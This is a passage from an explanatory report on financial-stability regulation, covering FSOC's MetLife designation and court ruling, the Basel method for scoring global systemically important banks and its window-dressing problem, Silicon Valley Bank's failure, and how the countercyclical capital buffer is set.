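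Anyone can compare GE Capital's figures before and after its restructuring. For AIG and Prudential, the clearest public change was in the council's membership. The secrecy protects confidential business information, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether a company was released for sound reasons or political ones.

### MetLife's 17 months under review

FSOC told MetLife on 16 July 2013 that the company had reached Stage 3, the detailed review. The council had completed the first two stages without telling MetLife. Over the next year, MetLife met officials 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. FSOC proposed the designation on 4 September 2014, held a hearing on 3 November, and made its final decision by nine votes to one on 18 December. The review had taken about 17 months, most of them before the formal proposal.

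MetLife was the only one of the four companies to sue, which it did in January 2015. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) ordered the council to rescind the designation because it was arbitrary and capricious. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that MetLife's victory surprised many observers.

MetLife argued that it was not eligible for designation because its foreign insurance business did not count as "financial", which would have put it below the 85 percent threshold. Collyer rejected this argument, and the council pointed out that MetLife had told the Federal Reserve the opposite in 2000, when it wanted a different legal status. Collyer ruled for the company on three other issues: its vulnerability to distress, the losses its distress would cause, and the cost of designation.

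### Vulnerability to distress

In its 2012 guidance, the council said it would use leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation to judge how vulnerable a company was to distress. When it designated MetLife, it used them only to judge how much damage the company's distress would do. Collyer held that an agency may change its approach but must acknowledge and explain the change. The council had done neither, and its lawyers argued in court that its position had never changed.

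The council replied that it had never promised to estimate the probability of distress. It argued that a company's weaknesses matter because they help its troubles spread. For instance, an insurer that relies on short-term debt is more likely to run out of cash, and also more likely to sell assets in a hurry when it does. The council also thought that requiring a probability would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold.

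Collyer was more convincing about the guidance, which did separate a company's vulnerability from the effects of its distress. She was less convincing when she treated a promise to assess vulnerability as a promise to estimate the likelihood of distress. An engineer can report that a bridge has weak supports without estimating the odds that it will collapse this year, and the council could reasonably have assessed MetLife's vulnerability without estimating its odds of distress.

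This part of the ruling was also narrow. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* describes the Chamber's broader argument that Congress had required the council to consider the potential for distress first. Collyer relied instead on the council's guidance, so the council could solve the problem by openly changing that guidance, as it did in 2023.

### Estimating the losses

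The council had also defined a threat to financial stability as damage to financial markets severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". Collyer found that the council had listed who was exposed to MetLife without showing that their losses would do that much harm, and wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". For example, investors held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife-backed security, and the council wrote only that they "could sustain losses". It did not estimate the losses, identify the institutions that would have to respond, or explain how markets would then be disrupted.

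Much of the dispute was about collateral, the assets a borrower pledges to a lender in case it cannot repay. MetLife wanted the council to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from its estimate of exposures. The council refused because lenders might sell the collateral all at once, which would push down prices and hurt other holders of the same assets.

Suppose a bank has lent an insurer $10 billion and holds $9 billion of bonds as collateral. The council's method would count a $10 billion exposure. If the insurer paid back nothing and the bank sold the bonds at full value, the bank would lose $1 billion. If many lenders were selling and the bonds fetched 10 percent less, it would lose $1.9 billion, and other owners of those bonds would lose money too. The council was right that collateral doesn't remove the danger, but the $10 billion figure matches neither loss, and the council had not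 estimated the effect of falling prices.

The council's best defence is that Congress asked only whether distress "could" threaten stability. Nobody can forecast exactly which institutions will panic, and Collyer came close to demanding that. Under her own standard of review, she was also not supposed to replace the council's judgment with hers. Even so, the council could have described a few scenarios, with a range of losses for each, without claiming to predict what would happen. A court could then have seen how the council reasoned from MetLife's distress to a damaged economy.

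### The cost of designation

The council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the agency should have considered cost before regulating power plants. Congress had told the agency to regulate if doing so was "appropriate and necessary", and the justices held that a decision cannot be appropriate if it ignores cost. Section 113 also uses the word "appropriate", requiring the council to consider any other "risk-related factors" that it "deems appropriate".

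The council argued that cost has nothing to do with whether a company's distress could threaten the country. It also pointed out that Congress had expressly required cost-benefit analysis elsewhere in the Dodd-Frank Act, which suggested that Congress had left it out of section 113 on purpose. In any case, the Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards for insurers, so most of the cost was unknown.

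Collyer answered that the cost of designation could be a risk. MetLife claimed that designation would cost it billions of dollars, which might weaken the company, and the council had not responded. She also found it inconsistent for the council to assume that standards that had not yet been written would bring benefits while ignoring their costs.

Collyer's point about consistency is strong, but her reading of the statute is open to doubt. The word "appropriate" described the decision to regulate in the power plant case, but in section 113 it describes the extra risk factors the council may choose to add to a list, which seems to give the council more freedom. Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* defended her conclusion, arguing that a council that ignores costs cannot know whether a designation does more harm than good. Dechert's lawyers had represented the Chamber of Commerce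 in support of MetLife, so the firm was not neutral.

### How the appeal ended

Treasury Secretary Jack Lew strongly disagreed with the ruling (Lambert 2016, *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*), and the government appealed. Dechert predicted that the appeal would probably still be pending when the officials who had brought it left office. The Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018.

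No appeals court therefore decided whether Collyer was right about the designation. Her ruling does not bind other courts because she was a trial judge, although any company that FSOC designates in future will surely cite it. The remedy may also worry the council, because section 113 does not let judges send a decision back to the agency for a better explanation, as they often can in other cases. If the council loses because it explained itself badly, it has to start again, and MetLife's first review took 17 months.

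### Predictions after *Loper Bright*

The Supreme Court has since ended Chevron deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. FSOC asked for Chevron deference on both cost and vulnerability in the MetLife case, which it could not do today. If a court decided that section 113 requires FSOC to consider cost, a new administration could not remove that requirement by rewriting the guidance.

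The justices, however, left in place the deferential review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices, and section 113 prescribes such review for designations. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an agency's forecast about the effects of looser media ownership rules, even though the data were thin. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which concerned the environmental review of a railway, it told courts to give agencies substantial deference on fact-heavy judgments. These cases suggest that a court should accept a reasonable forecast of how a company's distress would spread if the council explains the forecast and addresses the main objections.

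They would not have saved every part of the MetLife designation. MetLife would probably still win on vulnerability, because the rule against changing course without explanation does not depend on Chevron. A judge today might be more forgiving than Collyer about losses, but would still expect the council to connect its figures to its conclusion.

The phrase "threat to the financial stability of the United States" could cause the most legal trouble. If judges must define it, they could reject both the 2023 definition and the "severe damage" threshold proposed in 2026. Alternatively, Congress may have left its meaning to the council's judgment, which *Loper Bright* still allows. No company has had reason to bring the question to court because there have been no new designations.

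### Why designations stopped

The Congressional Research Service offers three possible explanations for the lack of designations since 2014. There may be no large nonbank companies left whose failure would threaten the system, though the largest have generally grown since 2018. Council members may doubt that designation reduces risk. Or designation may have become politically impossible.

Its analysts find several reasons to believe the last of these. Too few companies were designated, so each of the four could complain that its rivals were treated better. Three of the four were insurers, so the industry could portray designation as an attempt to bring federal regulation into a business that Congress had left to the states. The process was also slow, and the Federal Reserve struggled to adapt bank rules to other kinds of company. It issued a final order setting stricter standards for GE Capital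 in July 2015, just over two years after the company's designation. It never finalized such standards for the three insurers, and the Congressional Research Service mistakenly reports that it finalized none for any of the four.

Saguato (2022), in *Rethinking the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, argues that the council's activity rises and falls with elections because the Treasury Secretary chairs it. He suggests having the chair of the Federal Reserve co-chair the council with the Secretary, or moving the council's work to a new body inside the Federal Reserve. Either change could make that work steadier, but would also give more power to officials whom voters cannot easily remove.

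### The 2026 audit

Auditors have since examined the designation process, but with limited results. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) covers December 2019 to July 2024. The inspectors general, who are the internal watchdogs of the agencies on FSOC, assessed whether the 2023 guidance was adequate to address threats to financial stability, how far FSOC's members had helped to write it, and how it had changed the process.

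They found that the guidance reflected FSOC's legal powers and that the council had documented its work with member agencies. Those agencies indicated in a questionnaire that the process helped the council do its job. These answers are weak evidence that the process works, because the agencies were assessing a council they belong to, during a period when it made no designations.

The inspectors general declined to judge whether the guidance was sufficient. Their working group began in March 2024, and the council proposed replacing the guidance before they published their findings on 30 July 2026. The inspectors general expected the new version to change the process considerably.

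The inspectors general raised one "matter of concern", which was that FSOC's committee on nonbank designations had not met during the period, even though its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for designation and that other committees were monitoring risks. The inspectors general accepted this and suggested changing the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review. That would end the breach, but it would also remove a regular occasion for officials to ask whether they should be reviewing a company.

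### The market utilities that stayed designated

FSOC can also designate financial market utilities, which transfer payments or complete trades for the rest of the financial system, and these designations have been far more durable. It designated eight in 2012, including the Options Clearing Corporation, which stands between buyers and sellers of US options, and CLS Bank International, which settles currency trades. The Congressional Research Service's November 2025 report still lists all eight as designated.

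Its analysts think these designations avoided controversy because they changed little. A market utility keeps its existing regulator, while a designated insurer comes under a new supervisor, the Federal Reserve. The stricter rules concern risk management, which is already central to a utility's business. Designation also brings benefits, including interest-bearing accounts at the Federal Reserve and access to its emergency lending.

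The law also makes these designations harder to undo. FSOC does not have to review them every year, and a utility that fails to persuade the council cannot challenge the decision in court. The designations' survival is therefore not proof that everyone accepts them. But the danger from a clearing house is also easier to see than the danger from an insurer, because a clearing house that stopped working would immediately affect everyone who trades through it.

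Even so, the designation of utilities has faced some political opposition. In the 2017–2018 Congress, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished both designation powers, but it did not become law.

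## How global banks are scored for systemic importance

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of bank regulators from the main financial centres, identifies global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) mostly by formula, whereas FSOC has to argue each designation separately. Every year the committee collects the same types of data from the world's largest banks, gives each bank a score and compares the scores with fixed thresholds. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis, then publishes the list of G-SIBs.

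The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy, regardless of how likely the failure is. The 2021 edition of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the rulebook chapter that contains the method, states this explicitly, so the rules leave no room for the dispute over likelihood that FSOC and MetLife had in court. Likelihood matters only at the next step, where the banks whose failure would do the most damage must hold the most extra capital to make failure less likely.

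### Five categories and thirteen indicators

The Committee starts with a sample of the world's 75 largest banks, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add. For each of 13 indicators, it divides a bank's amount by the total for the whole sample and multiplies the result by 10,000. This gives a score in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 3 percent of the total scores 300. The indicators belong to five categories, each counting for a fifth of the final score.

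Norland Bank, an invented example, has the following shares:

| Category | Indicators, with their weight in the final score | Norland's share | Norland's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | 3% | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims (10%), foreign liabilities (10%) | 2% | 200 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets and liabilities with other financial firms (6.67% each), securities issued (6.67%) | 4% | 400 |
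| Substitutability | Client assets in custody (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) | 3.5% | 350 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives (6.67%), assets without a market price (6.67%), securities held for trading or sale (6.67%) | 2.5% | 250 |

The five scores add up to 1,500, so Norland's average is 300. A bank becomes a G-SIB at 130 points, and each bucket above that cut-off is 100 points wide. Norland falls in bucket 2 (230 to 329 points), which carries a surcharge of 1.5 percent. The surcharge is extra shareholders' equity, measured as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. If Norland has €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €15 billion of equity on top of the ordinary requirement.

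Designing the formula still required judgment, because nobody has shown that complexity matters exactly as much as size. The Committee considered statistical models that estimate each bank's contribution to systemic risk, but thought them too undeveloped to rely on. It also capped the substitutability category at 500 points after finding that the category affected banks dominant in payments, underwriting or custody more than intended.

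The cap on the substitutability score can move a bank down a bucket. The 2019 edition of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* gives the example of a hypothetical bank that holds a fifth of the sample's custody assets. Its substitutability score would be 837 without the cap. The cap lowers its total score from 350 to 283, which moves it from bucket 3 to bucket 2.

### The 2026 list

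The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026. *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, lists all 29 banks by bucket. The Basel Committee's web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the score ranges and the data behind the scores.

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
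| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks, including Deutsche Bank, MUFG, Santander and Wells Fargo |

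Regulators try to keep the top bucket empty, so that its 3.5 percent surcharge discourages the largest banks from growing further. If a bank reached it, the Committee would add a higher bucket.

Only two banks changed buckets in 2026. BNP Paribas moved up to bucket 3, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down to bucket 1. The year before, Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up and Deutsche Bank moved down (Financial Stability Board [FSB], 2025). The FSB attributed the changes in both years mainly to the complexity of the banks' business. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reports that the same 29 banks have been on the list since 2023, when Bank of Communications joined and Credit Suisse and UniCredit left.

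G-SIBs must also prepare plans for their own failure and issue debt that regulators can write down or convert into shares in a crisis. These requirements and the surcharge take effect slowly. The 2025 list used data from the end of 2024, and on the same schedule the 2026 list reflects balance sheets at the end of 2025. BNP Paribas has until 1 January 2028 to meet its higher surcharge, two years after the date of the figures. A lower surcharge can apply immediately unless the national authority delays it.

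### How far judgment can change the result

A bank's supervisors at home or abroad can propose overriding the formula only in exceptional cases, which the Basel Committee expects to be rare. They do this once the scores are ready, and can propose adding a bank that scored below 130. The Committee makes a recommendation, and the FSB and national authorities decide.

A proposal to adjust a bank's score must make a material difference, for example by changing the bank's surcharge. It must also rest on documented evidence about the damage the bank's failure would do, such as evidence of a major restructuring that the indicators miss. Supervisors cannot argue that the bank is unlikely to fail, or that its home country is well prepared to close it down.

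Norland's home supervisor needs a stronger case to argue for a lower surcharge than for a higher one, and the reverse is true for a foreign supervisor. The Committee explains this difference by saying that it sets minimum standards. The arrangement also makes it harder for a country to favour its own bank or handicap a foreign rival.

This form of guided discretion leaves very little room for judgment. FSOC's 2012 screen for nonbanks only selected companies for closer study, whereas the Basel score usually determines the outcome. The Committee publishes the thresholds, the sample totals and each bank's indicators, so Norland can check its own score and work out how much business it would have to shed to move into a lower bucket.

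### A bank's score depends on its peers

Because each indicator is a share of a total, a bank's score can change even if the bank stays the same. Suppose Norland doesn't change for a year while every other bank in the sample shrinks by 10 percent. Norland's share of each total rises, its score goes from 300 to 332, and it moves into bucket 3. It now needs €20 billion of extra equity instead of €15 billion, although its failure would do no more direct damage than before.

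The totals have changed a lot. The Basel Committee reports that the sample's privately traded derivatives fell from €640 trillion at the end of 2013 to €503 trillion at the end of 2017, then rose to €716 trillion by the end of 2024. These are face values, which the parties use to calculate payments and which far exceed the money at risk. A bank with a constant €20 trillion of these contracts would have scored 313 on this indicator in 2013, 398 in 2017 and 279 in 2024.

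When one bank corrects a mistake in its data, the sample total changes, and so does every other bank's score. Exchange rates also affect scores, because the Committee converts most figures into euros at the 31 December rate. A rise in the dollar therefore increases the American banks' shares.

Relative scores can also hide growth in the whole system. The sample's total exposures grew by 69 percent between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024. A bank that grew at the same pace would have kept the same size score, even though its failure could cause much larger losses. The scores would also barely change if every large bank expanded the same risky business at once.

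There is still a reasonable case for relative scoring. It adjusts for inflation and economic growth without changes to the thresholds, which the Committee has kept at their end-2012 levels. Other banks may also be able to take over a failed bank's customers more easily when the banking system is larger. The case weakens as more banks grow at the same time.

The Federal Reserve, which sets the surcharges for US banks, also calculates a second score using fixed amounts instead of the sample totals, and applies whichever score gives the higher surcharge. This second score does not depend on a bank's peers, but it gradually rises with inflation and growth unless the Federal Reserve updates the formula. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed recalibrating its surcharges to match actual systemic risk more closely, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of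 Capital Framework Part I* (2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize the surcharge rule. The Federal Reserve was also considering a way to adjust fixed-dollar thresholds in its regulations every five years.

### Shrinking at year-end

The indicators for payments, underwriting and trading volume cover a whole year. The other ten, which make up about 87 percent of the score, have come mainly from year-end balance sheets. A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking for a few days around 31 December, a practice known as window-dressing.

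Norland has a strong reason to lower its new score of 332. If it loses only three points, it returns to bucket 2 and needs €5 billion less equity. Derivatives count for one-fifteenth of the score, so Norland could lose those points by cutting its share of the sample's derivatives by 0.45 percentage points, or a little over €3 trillion of face value at the 2024 total. It could cancel contracts that offset one another, or postpone new ones until January.

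A year-end dip doesn't prove that a bank is trying to lower its G-SIB score, because clients also trade less over the holidays and banks may want tidy accounts for their investors. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* notes that the extent of window-dressing for the score was long unclear, in part because most banks' financial years end at the same time. To isolate the score's effect, researchers have to compare banks that have more to gain from lowering it with banks that have less, or estimate some other way what would have happened without it.

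In a 2024 working paper for the Basel Committee, Naylor, Corrias and Welz looked for a causal link between the G-SIB framework and banks' year-end behaviour. They used a quantitative impact study, in which regulators collect data from banks to test the effects of a rule. The Committee's consultation paper, *Global systemically important banks*, cites their paper as supporting analysis. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*, the Committee's research attributed about half of the observed year-end contractions to window-dressing by G-SIBs, and banks made particularly large adjustments to their derivatives. The other half presumably has ordinary causes, so treating the whole dip as manipulation would exaggerate the problem.

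A 2021 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, estimated that without window-dressing, up to 13 European Union banks would have faced closer supervision and higher capital requirements (Jones, 2024, *Global banking watchdog cracks down on big lenders gaming capital rules*). Even a few such banks would be a serious matter, since the list has only 29.

Three trade associations for banks and derivatives dealers, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, disputed that the Committee had "robust evidence" of window-dressing. They are not neutral, because their members would have to meet any stricter rule. Their objection to the exact figure of one half has some merit, because that estimate depends on assumptions about how banks would otherwise have behaved. The objection is less persuasive against the general finding that banks window-dress, since the rules reward a temporary reduction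 and banks can calculate the reward.

Window-dressing also makes it harder to tell whether the regime works. Jones reports that a separate Committee study found G-SIBs had become less important in all five categories over a decade and appeared to have adjusted their balance sheets in response to the framework. The surcharge did what regulators wanted only to the extent that banks kept those adjustments in place rather than reversing them every January.

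### The Basel Committee's response

*Global systemically important banks* (Basel Committee, March 2024) called window-dressing "unacceptable" because it undermines the surcharge and can disrupt financial markets. When several large banks cut back on lending and trading in the same week, clients who need to borrow or trade over the new year may struggle to find anyone to deal with.

The Basel Committee proposed calculating most indicators from averages over the year. Banks could use quarter-end, month-end or daily figures, and the Committee preferred daily ones. A one-day cut at year-end that now removes three points from Norland's score would remove about 0.75 points under quarter-end averaging, 0.25 under month-end averaging and less than 0.01 under daily averaging. With quarterly figures, Norland could get the full benefit by shrinking four times a year, which might spread the disruption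 to March, June and September. With daily figures, it would have little choice but to become smaller, though banks would have to collect and check much more data.

The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window-dressing on 16 October 2026, more than two and a half years after the proposal, and opened a consultation on the wider scoring method the same day. The central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee had endorsed a review of the method's governance and transparency in March 2026, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026).

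The debate also covers the cost of reporting. Banks outside the main sample have had to publish their indicators if their exposures are above €200 billion. Walker (2026) reports in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that raising the threshold to €350 billion would cut the number of these banks by 60 percent.

### A simple size line and Silicon Valley Bank

Size alone is much easier to measure, and US law has used it to decide which banks must meet enhanced standards, such as stress tests and liquidity requirements. The Dodd-Frank Act set the threshold at $50 billion in assets. Critics complained that this covered ordinary regional banks whose failure would not endanger the country. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply enhanced standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. G-SIBs remained covered whatever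 their size. Some lawmakers have considered a similar threshold for AI developers, based on spending.

The Federal Reserve used its discretion in 2019 to write lighter rules for most banks in the middle group. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, then grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to more than $200 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

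Two days later, the government invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect all the bank's depositors. Before the bank failed, officials had treated it as too small for the full standards, so they missed a risk that they later judged to be systemic.

One reading is that the higher threshold contributed to the failure. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review, published in April 2023 by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, that the looser rules and less assertive supervision had made it harder to deal with the bank's problems. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have faced a tougher liquidity requirement, and the Fed estimated that it would have fallen about 9 percent short in December 2022. It would also have had a stress test before 2024, when its first was due under the 2019 rules.

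The other reading is that the line made little difference. The bank's managers had neglected the basic risk that rising interest rates pose to holders of long-term bonds, and supervisors already knew that the bank was badly run. It had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, but nobody had forced it to fix them in time. The Federal Reserve's stress tests in those years assumed a recession with low interest rates, so the bank might have passed. A liquidity rule designed for a month of withdrawals might not have helped much either, because customers took out about a quarter of the deposits in a day.

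A more elaborate score would not have flagged Silicon Valley Bank either. The bank is absent from the Basel Committee's published samples, and its assets would have given it only about 20 points for size. The Basel method also does not measure the likelihood of failure, which was the bank's main problem. Credit Suisse was on the G-SIB list and held the extra capital, but still needed a rescue by UBS in the month Silicon Valley Bank failed.

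The two readings of the higher threshold are partly compatible. Congress did not force the Federal Reserve to relax the rules for a $200 billion bank, so officials bear much of the responsibility for how they used their discretion. But before the 2018 law, enhanced standards applied automatically to a bank of that size. Afterwards, officials had to decide that the standards were worth imposing, at a time when the bank was growing quickly and still looked profitable.

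## How the countercyclical capital buffer is set and released

To build up the countercyclical capital buffer, national authorities have to ask every bank for more capital while lending is booming, borrowers are paying on time and few people expect a crisis. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors faced the same difficulty with a single bank. The buffer is a simple example of guided discretion, because the Basel Committee provides a formula that turns the credit-to-GDP gap into a suggested rate, and national authorities make the decision.

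### What the buffer is for

Banks that make heavy losses often cut their lending, and the buffer is meant to help them avoid this. Suppose that Norland Bank, the invented bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, has €100 billion of equity and must hold equity worth 10 percent of those assets, including a countercyclical buffer of 1.25 percent. In a recession it loses €12 billion, and the remaining €88 billion is enough for only €880 billion of assets. Norland must raise new equity during a crisis or cut its assets by €120 billion. If the authorities cut the buffer to zero, the requirement falls to 8.75 percent, or €87.5 billion, and Norland can absorb the loss without shrinking.

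The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives this protection of lending as the buffer's main aim. A higher buffer may also slow a boom by making loans more expensive, but the Committee treats that as a side benefit. It does not want authorities to use the buffer to manage the economy or asset prices. In *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) defend this modest aim by arguing that economists know little about how capital requirements affect lending during a boom.

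Unlike the surcharge for global banks, which depends on how important a bank is, the buffer depends on where the bank lends. Every bank with loans in a country faces that country's rate on those loans, whether or not it contributed to the boom. An international bank uses a weighted average of the rates in the countries where it lends. If Norland has 60 percent of its loans in a country with a rate of 1.25 percent and the rest in a country with a rate of zero, its buffer is 0.75 percent, or €7.5 billion. Regulators elsewhere must apply a country's rate, up to 2.5 percent, to their own banks' loans there, so that foreign banks cannot undercut local ones. A country may set a rate above 2.5 percent, but other regulators need not match the excess.

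A bank that falls into its buffer can stay open. It faces limits on dividends and bonuses until it has rebuilt its capital.

### From credit data to a buffer rate

Officials begin with the credit-to-GDP ratio, which is the total debt of households and non-financial businesses, including bonds and loans from abroad, divided by a year's GDP. The Committee chose this broad measure because a boom financed by other lenders can still hurt banks when it ends. It left out government debt because that tends to rise in recessions and fall in good times, which would hide the credit cycle.

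A high ratio does not by itself mean that credit is excessive, because the ratio tends to rise over decades as a financial system develops. Officials therefore compare it with its own long-run trend. They estimate the trend with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard method for drawing a smooth line through uneven data. If *c* is the ratio in each quarter *t*, the filter finds the trend values *μ* that make this sum as small as possible:

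Σ (*c*ₜ − *μ*ₜ)² + *λ* Σ [(*μ*ₜ₊₁ − *μ*ₜ) − (*μ*ₜ − *μ*ₜ₋₁)]²

The first part grows when the line strays from the data, and the second when the line bends. The smoothing parameter *λ* sets the weight on the second part. At zero, the line follows every bump in the data, and at a very high value it is almost straight. Economists who study business cycles usually set *λ* at 1,600 for quarterly data. The Basel Committee assumes that credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles, so it sets *λ* at 400,000, which is roughly 1,600 times four to the fourth power. With *λ* this high, a boom of a few years barely moves the trend and shows up as a gap instead.

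The Committee uses a one-sided version of the filter. For each quarter, officials run the calculation on the data up to that quarter and keep only the last point of the trend line. The trend for 2006 therefore contains no information from 2008, which officials in 2006 could not have had.

The suggested buffer, known as the guide, is zero when the gap between ratio and trend is 2 percentage points or less, and 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets when it is 10 or more. Between those points it rises in a straight line:

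buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

A country with a ratio of 150 and a trend of 144 has a gap of 6, which is halfway between 2 and 10, so the guide is 1.25 percent. If the ratio rises to 152 while the trend stays the same, the guide rises to 1.875 percent. The scale lacks the steep steps between G-SIB buckets. The same approach might suit other quantities that grow gradually, such as AI research automation.

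The Basel Committee illustrates the calculation with British data from before and during the financial crisis. The last column below applies the formula.

| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio | Trend | Gap | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, second | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2004, third | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006, first | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006, third | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
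| 2007, third | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009, first | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The British crisis began in the third quarter of 2007. The guide would have become positive three years before the crisis and reached its maximum one year before it. But the gap kept growing during the crisis, because credit was still rising and, by early 2009, GDP was falling. An authority that followed the formula exactly would have kept the buffer at its maximum when banks most needed to use it.

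### Where officials use judgment

Partly for this reason, the Committee does not make the guide binding. Authorities must calculate it, publish it regularly and take it into account, but it need not dominate their decision. They may give more weight to house prices, banks' funding costs, borrowers' ability to repay or surveys of lenders. They must explain what information they used and, if their rate differs from the guide, why.

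Many authorities watch several indicators. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, report that the Bank of England had adopted a set of 18, including the gap, while the Swiss, Norwegian and Indian central banks monitored smaller sets. Many of the indicators on these lists track property markets. Watching several indicators lets officials notice things that the gap misses, but it also makes it easier to find one that supports doing nothing.

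Authorities announce an increase in the buffer rate up to 12 months before it takes effect, so that banks have time to retain profits or issue shares, whereas a cut takes effect at once. The Committee recommends that officials review the rate at least every quarter, partly because the credit cycle could turn before an announced increase takes effect. In Britain, an authority that announced the maximum rate in the third quarter of 2006, with a year's notice, would have had the full buffer in place only as the crisis began.

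The Committee also recommends that authorities say how long they expect a release to last. A bank that expects the requirement to return in six months may keep the capital instead of lending against it. Banks are free to use the released capital, although supervisors can stop a bank from paying it out to shareholders if that would be imprudent.

When risks recede gradually, authorities can lower the buffer in stages. In a crisis the Committee wants a prompt release, but officials have little to guide them except their own judgment. Drehmann and colleagues looked for an indicator that reliably marks the start of a crisis. The best of the economic measures, a fall in credit growth below 8 percent, coincided with just over 40 percent of crises. Corporate bond spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with the government, did better in the recent past. They passed two percentage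 points in three of the four crises with usable data, but did so almost as readily when there was no crisis. In *Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, an earlier study behind the Basel guide, Drehmann, Borio and colleagues suggested that bank losses combined with measures of credit conditions might work for the release, but concluded that a fully rule-based mechanism might not be possible.

### How past crises set the thresholds

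The Committee chose the gap because it had given the best warning of past banking crises. Drehmann and colleagues gathered data on 36 countries, in some cases from 1960, and identified 49 crises. They had enough credit data to test the gap on 36 of those crises. They counted a warning as correct if a crisis began within three years and false otherwise. They ignored the two years after the start of each crisis because predicting a crisis that is already under way is of little use.

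| Gap at which the warning starts | Crises missed | False signals, as a share of quarters with no crisis ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 38% |
| 6 | 25% | 21% |
| 10 | 33% | 11% |
| 14 | 58% | 5% |

A threshold of 2 missed about four of the 36 crises, and a threshold of 10 missed about 12. A country with one crisis in 24 years has 19 ordinary years, excluding the three years before the crisis and the two after it. At these error rates, the gap would give false signals in about seven of those 19 years with a threshold of 2, and in about two with a threshold of 10.

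No other single indicator predicted crises as well as the credit-to-GDP gap. GDP growth could also predict two-thirds of crises, but only with false signals in 42 percent of ordinary quarters, compared with 11 percent for the gap. Property prices rose before crises but usually began to fall well before the crisis itself, so a buffer tied to them would have shrunk too early. Banks' profits and losses were a poor guide to how dangerous a boom had become, since most banks make money in any boom.

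The Basel Committee wanted the lower threshold to give at least two to three years' warning without requiring capital in normal times. It wanted the upper threshold low enough for the buffer to be full before a major crisis. Between the two thresholds, the buffer rises in proportion to the gap. A gap slightly above 2 is often a false alarm, but even a gap of 3 leads to a buffer of only 0.31 percent. The full 2.5 percent applies at a level where false alarms are much rarer. Because a false alarm at a low gap requires little extra capital, officials can act on a lower probability of danger.

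The error rates may make the indicator look worse or better than it is. Drehmann and colleagues point out that their test counts a warning four years before a crisis as false, although extra capital would have been useful. The same applies to warnings before severe banking strain that stops short of a full crisis, as in Germany in the early 2000s. But researchers used much the same crises to choose the indicator and to measure its performance, which usually makes an indicator look better than it will on new cases. Many of the 36 crises also belong to the single worldwide event of 2007 and 2008, so they are not independent tests.

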